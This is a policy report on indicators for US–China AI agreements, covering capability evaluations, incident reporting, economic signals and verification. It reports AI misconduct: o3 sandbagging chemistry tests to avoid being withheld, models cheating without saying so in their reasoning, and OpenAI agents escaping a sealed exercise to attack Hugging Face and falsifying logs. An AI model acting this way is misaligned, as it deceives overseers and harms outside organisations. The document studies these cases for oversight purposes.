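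Models can also deliberately underperform without any instruction from the developer. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one test, OpenAI's o3 read that a model scoring above 50% on chemistry questions would not be released, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers then trained o3 to avoid such behaviour, which reduced the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this recognition itself lowered the rate, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

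Later work suggests that testers will find it hard to disguise an inspection. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment with some countermeasures against snooping, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment as it worked. UK AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so that reasoning is not a dependable warning. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

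None of this proves that current models commonly hide dangerous abilities. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would be more worried if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

For a trigger, a high score is much better evidence than a low one. If a model completes a 32-step network takeover in front of witnesses and the testers have ruled out cheating, it has the ability. A failure could be due to weak ability, poor tools, or the model holding back.

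### How much warning a score gives

Left to themselves, evaluations give very little lead time, because the model already has the dangerous ability when it passes the test. Negotiators can gain time by setting the threshold below the dangerous level, as Karnofsky suggests with his buffer. If ability grows at a steady rate, the lead time is:

lead time = doubling time × log2(dangerous level ÷ threshold)

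Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 160-hour tasks, the agreement sets the threshold at 40 hours, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The lead time is then 4 × log2(160/40) = 8 months. If detection takes one month, agreement one and the response six, the usable margin is 8 − (1 + 1 + 6) = 0 months.

The measurement error is larger than this lead time, since the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about 18 months of progress at the same rate of growth. UK AISI has also found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete is doubling faster than before, and that recent models have exceeded earlier trends, so a buffer based on past growth could be too small.

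The gap between internal use and release further delays a rival's evaluation. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival needs a month to test the public version, the rival gets its first results in June, although the developer or its government could have been using the model since January. The gap for GPT-4 was about seven months. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

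Companies sometimes shorten the wait by disclosing a model's possible capabilities before release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached its Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Beijing had almost four weeks' notice before the release only because OpenAI chose to give it.

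Evaluations are more useful as a warning of which capabilities will soon be free to download. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the world has about that long to repair its software after a closed model gets a dangerous score. Allowing one month for detection, one for agreement and three for repairs leaves a margin of −1 to 2 months. At the 2025 lag of six to ten months, the margin would have been 1 to 5 months. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag may not hold for the more recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

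### A trigger for published models

Capability evaluations are the most visible indicator for open-weight models and among the least visible for unreleased ones. They give little warning unless the threshold is set well below the dangerous level of capability, in which case many models that are not dangerous also trigger it. A single headline score is easy to dispute. Results are much harder to dispute when both states have the same weights, run the same tests and can repeat any result they doubt.

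An agreement could require a developer to offer a new model as an online service for 30 days before publishing its weights. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days with Kimi K3, and British and American testers had first results within seven. Both states would run the agreed tests during the 30 days, and a high score would delay publication until software companies had been warned and had time to fix the flaws. China would bear most of the burden at first, because its companies publish more of their best models. Beijing would reasonably expect something in return, most obviously test results from American models before their release.

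## Incident reports

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas a capability evaluation measures what a model could do. Incidents are the only indicator that the United States and China have already agreed to exchange news about, through the channel Trump and Xi announced in September 2026.

### Number, severity or type

The simplest indicator would be the number of incidents in a period, say ten break-ins by AI agents in three months. That number depends on how dangerous the models are, but also on how many agents are running and how closely people watch them. A developer that ran twice as many agents would probably have about twice as many accidents, and outsiders rarely know how many it runs.

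A severity threshold would exclude minor incidents, but somebody has to rate each incident. Nuclear regulators use an international scale from 1 to 7, on which each level is roughly ten times as serious as the one below. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 a week later and to 7 on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had already rated it 6 on 15 March. If an agreement between the two countries had imposed new obligations at level 6, they would have disagreed for four weeks about whether those obligations applied.

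An agreement could define a trigger by the type of event, regardless of how much damage it causes. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be one likely reason for a US–China alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

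Reports can come from the victim, the developer, a government, or insiders who talk to journalists. The victim usually notices the damage first, while the developer has the records that show which model caused it.

### Five incidents from 2026

| Incident | When it happened | First notice to outsiders | Delay | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
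| Incident in a Google test | May | September | 3 to 5 months | Google |
| OpenAI model entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 5 days from the start | Hugging Face |
| False AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship | Spring | 18 September | About 3 months or more | Unnamed sources, to CNN |

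The victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, gave by far the quickest notice. OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a hacking exercise that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

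The Australian case took much longer to come out. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government apparently learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September. Google confirmed its May incident later that month.

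The first incidents in April, May and June happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about them only afterwards. If each company had reported within 15 days, governments would have had three warnings by 3 July, eight days before that attack began. This assumes that the companies noticed the incidents at the time, which is far from certain. Five cases are also too few for a reliable average, and the list leaves out undisclosed incidents.

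The fifth case involved China directly. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report circulated in the American military during the war with Iran, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays more of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report again and found the error.

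Neither government announced the incident, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argued that it deserved more attention than the speculation about rogue AI that followed the laboratory break-ins. The incident would also be awkward for negotiators. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in November that there were still no concrete scenarios for how an AI error could trigger a war, but the ship incident seems to provide a fairly concrete one.

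These cases qualify under some of the experts' definitions but not others. Triolo's would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the Australian one. Chan's would probably not cover the Australian case either, since OpenAI found no sign of serious harm. Sisson's two categories would cover all the laboratory accidents but not the ship case, in which an analyst believed a chatbot that was neither part of a research accident nor a weapon.

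### What the victim can see

An outsider harmed by an AI system is a witness the developer does not control, with its own logs, its own security staff and usually a reason to complain. A failure inside a laboratory leaves traces only on the developer's machines. If a model under test copies its weights to another server in the same building and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, a rival could learn of this only from a spy, an insider or the developer.

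A victim may not be able to tell who attacked it. Hugging Face already knew about a break-in four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, investigators would have had to work out the source from the traces left behind, some of which the agents had tampered with.

A victim could easily mistake a rival's accident for an attack. If an American agent strayed into a Chinese electricity company's network during a test, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn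 that leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Open-weight models also make incidents harder to report because the developer may not know what the models are doing. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that Chinese models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. If a company in Brazil ran a Chinese model on American servers and its agent broke into a hospital, neither Beijing nor Washington would obviously have to report it. An agreement could give that duty to whichever state first learned of the incident.

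### Why honest countries look worse

A trigger based on the number of reported incidents would punish whoever looks hardest for them. The reported number is:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose country A has 200 incidents in a year, detects 50% of them and reports 80% of those it detects. It then reports 200 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 incidents. Country B has 400 incidents, detects 25% and reports 20% of those, so it reports 400 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 20. A trigger set at 50 reported incidents would fire for A but not for B, although B had twice as many incidents.

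The 2026 record may be an example of this, since the laboratory cases in the table all come from American companies. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents, or they may have disclosed fewer. Beijing could cite the record as proof that American laboratories are reckless, and Washington could answer that its companies were more open. The public record is not enough to tell which is right.

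Companies also need a reason to report. If a developer would lose ten days of work by reporting an incident, and there is a 25% chance that someone else will expose it, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 10 / 0.25 = 40 days of lost work before reporting becomes the better choice. For a quiet failure inside a laboratory, where the chance of exposure may be only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 500 days. A moderate penalty can therefore encourage companies to report attacks on outsiders, but a rule covering internal failures would need whistleblowers or inspections to raise the chance of discovery. Reducing the work lost by reporting also helps.

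### The US–China channel

Before the September summit, the proposed notification system was limited to threats to national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that it could include warnings about rogue AI operating anywhere in the world, and notice that a state's own autonomous system had done something the other might take for an attack. After the summit, both governments called it a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents ("SI incidents" in the American version). Neither explained what a notice would contain, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted this omission in the White House fact sheet.

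According to EconoTimes, Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either government quickly and directly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This is narrower than a warning about rogue AI anywhere, and would exclude incidents that one state discovered in the other's models. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that the "joint guardrails" Trump announced after the Shenzhen meeting came without details.

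Several things remain undefined:

- *The threshold.* Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked AFP whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.
- *The people at each end.* Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel is for now an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, without a standing technical body. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.
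- *The companies.* Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to pass a report on.
- *The response.* The governments have not said what either should do after an alert, so the channel does not yet amount to a trigger.

Who handles incident reports matters because a finance minister can pass on a message but cannot interpret server logs. If agents from an American laboratory were operating uncontrolled in a Chinese network, engineers in Beijing would want internet addresses, a description of the agents' methods and a contact who could switch them off. Sisson proposes sending the most serious cases, such as those affecting nuclear command systems, quickly to both leaders.

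Military incidents may need their own line, as Jiang has proposed. The two armed forces' working group on accidents at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and another on crisis communications met in Washington earlier that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The case of the Chinese ship would fit a military line better than a channel about companies' models. Even so, after calling off a mistaken boarding, the Pentagon would have little wish to tell Beijing how close it had come.

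### Reporting duties at home

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September does not require the companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for the government to receive reports, but it has no regulatory powers. The binding rules come from the EU, a few US states and China.

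| Rule | What someone must report | Deadline | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Developer |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Developer |
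| New York, from 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Developer |
| China | Significant cybersecurity incidents, whatever caused them | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Operator of the affected network |

The EU AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay", but the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines in days. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the break-ins of 2026 best. But the duties apply to developers that offer their models in the EU, so a company could question whether they cover a model it is still testing.

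California's definition is narrower than its name suggests. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that an agent that entered a statistics portal and injured nobody fits neither category. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack come closer to fitting the second.

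These deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. A company that rarely checks its logs therefore has longer to report than one that checks them every day, and the 84 days in the Medicare case may include weeks before anyone at OpenAI looked. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review the records of every test with internet access within, say, a week of running it.

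China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they belong to a general cybersecurity regime that puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. A Chinese hospital would have to report that an intruder had shut down its systems, but a Chinese laboratory whose agent had broken into a foreign company might have no equivalent duty. Beijing could probably get the information if it asked, since it has far more power over its companies than Washington has. According to Delo, another weakness is that some of the agencies that supervise AI lack technical skills, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

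The Chinese and American approaches would work better together. A victim's report quickly establishes that something happened, and a developer's report identifies the model. If both countries required both kinds of report, each could compare the reports it received at home with those the other passed on.

### Chernobyl and the Swedish alarms

The Soviet Union did not immediately announce the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes checked their own reactor, found no leak, and worked out from the wind that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident, but Moscow made a short announcement that evening.

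Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, an international conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under it, a state must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and the information needed to predict where the material will go. The state itself decides whether an accident qualifies, and the convention provides for no inspections to check that decision. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report those voluntarily.

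In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Other countries could detect the release and roughly locate it, but they could not use the measurements to make Russia admit responsibility.

AI incidents leave less reliable evidence abroad than nuclear accidents do. A break-in by an AI agent reaches other countries only if the agent gets onto their networks. An intruder can also route its traffic through machines anywhere, which makes it harder to trace than a radioactive cloud carried by the wind. A convention like the 1986 one on nuclear accidents would therefore work best for AI incidents that harm people abroad, which a rival is most likely to discover anyway. It might still prevent several days of suspicion.

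### Disease outbreaks

Health authorities have gone further in dealing with a state that stays silent. China had its first cases of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in November 2002 but did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In 2005 the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, which now require a state to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and notify the WHO within another 24 if it may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO.

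The WHO can also act on reports from journalists, laboratories or other countries. It then asks the state concerned to confirm them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked for information the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the rule allowed but much faster than in 2003.

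Reporting can still harm the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Its scientists had found the variant through careful monitoring, so the restrictions punished them for it. An AI agreement that required a pause in training after every report would likewise discourage laboratories from looking for incidents and reporting them.

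Negotiators could adapt the four questions without much difficulty to ask whether the system went beyond its instructions, whether it affected people or computers outside the developer's control, whether another state could mistake the event for an attack, and whether the same model is running elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusion both meet at least the first two conditions, although neither caused the kind of physical harm that many proposed definitions require. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of the WHO to receive press reports and demand an answer within a day, and neither would easily trust a body that the other controlled to do so.

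### An alarm for the next accident

Incident reports pass the visibility test when an AI system harms someone outside the laboratory, especially in the rival's country, but not when an accident happens inside the laboratory. In most of the 2026 cases, outsiders depended on the developer to tell them. A state could fairly treat a confirmed report as good evidence of danger, but it should infer little from an absence of reports.

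Incident reports give no warning of the incident itself. The attack on Hugging Face ended three days before anyone disclosed it. Reports can warn of a later, worse accident if it follows the same pattern. Suppose a small break-in comes 12 months before a dangerous one, agreement takes one month and the response takes six. With the 84-day (about 2.8-month) reporting delay of the Medicare case, the usable margin is 12 − (2.8 + 1 + 6) = 2.2 months. With a report after 15 days, it is 4.5 months. Nobody knows whether smaller incidents will precede the first dangerous accident, so the absence of incidents should never be a reason to relax an obligation.

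It is usually easy to establish that an incident happened if the victim has kept its records, but much harder to establish who was responsible and how severe it was. A trigger based on the number of incidents would lead to disputes over how openly each state reports them. The most workable trigger is a single event of an agreed type, such as an AI agent entering a computer outside its developer's control without permission. The first consequences should be easy to carry out: notice to the other government within 72 hours, preservation of the logs, a call between engineers and a new round of tests on the model. A heavier obligation should follow if the other side, a victim or the press exposes an incident that the responsible state knew about and had not reported in time.

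## Economic signals

Economic figures can change years before a dangerous AI system exists, or well after it appears. A company has to order chips and electricity before it can train a large model, so its spending rises early. Revenue and adoption follow once it has something to sell. Productivity and employment change last, after customers have reorganised their work, and by then many other things will have affected them. AI companies have also begun to report how much of their research AI does, which is the most direct sign of whether progress is about to accelerate.

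### Spending, orders and electricity

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital spending (on buildings and equipment) was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. Auditors check the companies' annual accounts more thoroughly than the quarterly ones, and nobody audits the forecasts.

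Orders come even earlier. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September, a total that does not separate chips from other purchases. The same article reports that Oracle expects its data centres to have more than 10 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of its 2028 financial year. If 100,000 H100s need 150 MW, that could run about 6.7 million of them, or six times the stock that Epoch AI attributes to China.

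Not all announced data centres are built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Two honest analysts can also get different totals for the same companies. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of capital spending in the first nine months of 2026, while a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion, so a trigger set at $500 billion would have been met only on Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft accounts for most of the gap. UDN puts its spending at $118.1 billion and the Turkish article at about $106 billion, probably because the lower figure leaves out equipment that Microsoft leases.

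Spending can also rise faster than computing power because prices go up. If equipment prices had risen by 20% over the year, the 84% increase in spending would have bought only 53% more equipment (1.84 / 1.2 ≈ 1.53).

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took in $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39% from a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. That figure includes ordinary web hosting as well as AI. AI developers' own revenue would be a clearer signal, but private companies need not publish their accounts. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and would then have to publish audited accounts. Still, revenue indicates demand better than it indicates danger, and Cunningham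 and colleagues note that outside investors pay for most of what AI laboratories spend.

Adoption figures mostly come from surveys. According to Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report, 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023.

AI has had little visible effect on productivity or employment so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

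The effect is much clearer inside an AI company. At Anthropic, juniors' share of technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But a company that builds AI is a poor guide to a national labour market. American technology companies also cut hiring after 2022, when interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended, around the time ChatGPT came into use. Both AI and these economic changes are therefore plausible causes of a shortage of junior programming jobs since then.

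### What each country publishes

| Signal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Over $210 billion in one quarter from four companies; auditors check annual accounts | Alibaba's 2025 plan for at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years; auditors check its accounts but not the plan |
| Electricity | Company forecasts, such as Oracle's 10 gigawatts | Monthly state totals for broad sectors, with no separate line for AI |
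| Revenue | Quarterly accounts of listed companies | Accounts of listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but not of ByteDance, which is private |
| Adoption | 40% of employees in 2025, from a survey | 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, from a state-run internet centre |
| Employment | Monthly official statistics | Monthly official statistics |

Amazon spent $75.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Alibaba originally planned to spend in three years, though Alibaba has since said it would exceed that plan. Much Chinese investment also comes from local governments and state funds, whose spending is harder to add up than that of four American companies. The adoption figures are not comparable, because the American figure covers employees who use AI at work and the Chinese figure covers anyone who uses generative AI.

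Revenue understates the use of Chinese models in particular. A company that downloads an open-weight model from DeepSeek and runs it on its own machines may pay DeepSeek nothing, so a revenue trigger would not count that use.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

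The Chinese outlet IT之家 described the method within a day in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated its level of automation.

Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow down. The index also depends on how raters score borderline tasks. If a stricter rater moved 10 of every 100 tasks from AL4 to AL3, the 26% would fall to 16%.

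Research may not speed up much even when AI does a large share of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but on 5 November METR published an outside estimate close to one. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It thought its index might exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that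 are easy to check, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate does not settle whether an agreement set to take effect at a doubling would have been triggered.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors asked when AI's contribution to AI research would become self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, and each round has to add more than the one before. They reduce this to a product of three numbers:

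return on research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return on research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper puts the return at about 1. It puts the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The remaining number, the effect of capability on research productivity, must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

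To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that gave engineers almost no benefit, according to evidence from the time. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. But it also suggests that the effect is growing, so it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

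This calculation would make a fragile trigger, because a treaty obligation could depend on how employees answered an informal poll. Over the same 16 points, a reported gain of just over nine times would reach 15%. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. That model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so it would need a larger gain to reach 15%, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

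Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Productivity and employment might hardly change while AI inside a laboratory improved very quickly. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stop an acceleration after a short spurt.

### Why a rival cannot check

The index depends on task records and Slack messages that nobody outside Anthropic can see. The rise in Claude's share from under 1% to 26% did not require larger buildings or new power lines, which outsiders could have seen. Beijing could read the number the next day but could not tell whether the true share was 10% or 50%.

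METR, an outside group invited by Anthropic, had eleven weeks of access to results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat, but he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it is even stronger against sharing that information with a rival state.

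Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could safely publish, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

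Economic effects may not expose a secret programme in time. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the wider effects of forbidden AI could come late if the violator used it only within one organisation, for instance to do AI research.

### Watching automation and robots

Scher and Thiergart's verification paper for MIRI proposes monitoring the economy. It suggests that public discussion of AI use, scientific studies, general economic statistics and private financial data would probably reveal when a country was getting large returns from automation. Scher and Thiergart also think outsiders could infer roughly how capable a country's AI systems are from their economic impact, if the systems are widely used. Learning about secret systems would require spies, hackers or whistleblowers.

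More specifically, they propose that states track the production and distribution of robots and robot parts as an early warning of many types of automation. Each state would open some normally private financial data and accept occasional inspections. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years, partly because robots built for the civilian economy would be widespread and so easier to monitor than a secret robotics programme.

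Robot counts would reverse the usual imbalance between China and the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Beijing might therefore see a robot threshold as a trap, as it could a compute threshold. Robot counts would also not measure software that automates research, which needs no factory.

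### Bubbles, secret programmes and official statistics

A boom in spending may reflect investors' optimism more than technical progress. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. One company, WorldCom, disguised billions of dollars of running costs as capital spending, and its auditor missed it. AI investors have already shown signs of doubt, with the four big companies losing almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. If these companies cut spending next year, they could be reacting to their share prices while research continues much as before.

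Unemployment is a disputable trigger because it also rises and falls with the business cycle. If it rose by one percentage point, a government that wanted the trigger to fire could blame AI, and one that did not could blame interest rates or tariffs. Economists would need years of data to settle the argument.

A state can also run a programme outside the market. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which cost roughly $2 billion, from nearly all of Congress. At the smuggler's price of $50,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion, which is about 2% of China's published defence budget for 2025 and too little to notice in national accounts.

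Governments also control the statistics that late signals depend on. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3%, and resumed months later with a method that left out students. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. According to a leaked 2007 US cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called his own province's output figures "man-made" and preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Such indicators make sense for an agreement too, since a rival has some chance of checking electricity use against its own observations.

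### Verdict on early and late signals

Early signals give more warning than any other economic figure. They are fairly visible in the United States but less so in China, where state funding and private companies leave gaps in the data. Suppose a company signs a large power contract 24 months before a dangerous model could exist. If the rival learns of it four months later from the quarterly accounts, agreement takes one month and the response takes six, the usable margin is 24 − (4 + 1 + 6) = 13 months. Agreed accounting rules could settle most disputes over total spending, but not over whether a boom means danger.

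As with chip stocks, a trigger on each large site would therefore work better than one on a national total. The duty to declare a site could begin when a company signs a contract for more than, say, 100 MW of electricity, before any construction is visible by satellite.

Late signals give too little lead time and are too easy to dispute, even when governments publish the statistics honestly. If employment changed six months after the danger arose and the governments needed nine months to detect the change, agree and respond, they would finish responding 15 months after the danger arose. Late signals could still inform a yearly review of the other thresholds.

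The share of a company's research that is automated is the most useful signal and the hardest to observe. Until someone can verify the share a company declares, it should trigger no more than a visit by evaluators whom both governments accept, because a heavier duty would reward whichever company reported the lowest figure.

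## Verifying declared figures with limited access

Limited access means agreed checks that let a rival confirm a declared figure without seeing models, code or data. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, recommends missile inspections by the United States and Russia as a model for AI. For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. The inspections showed the Americans that no banned missile had left, but not how the Russians built the permitted ones. AI is harder to check this way because anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them.

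### A scheme in five steps

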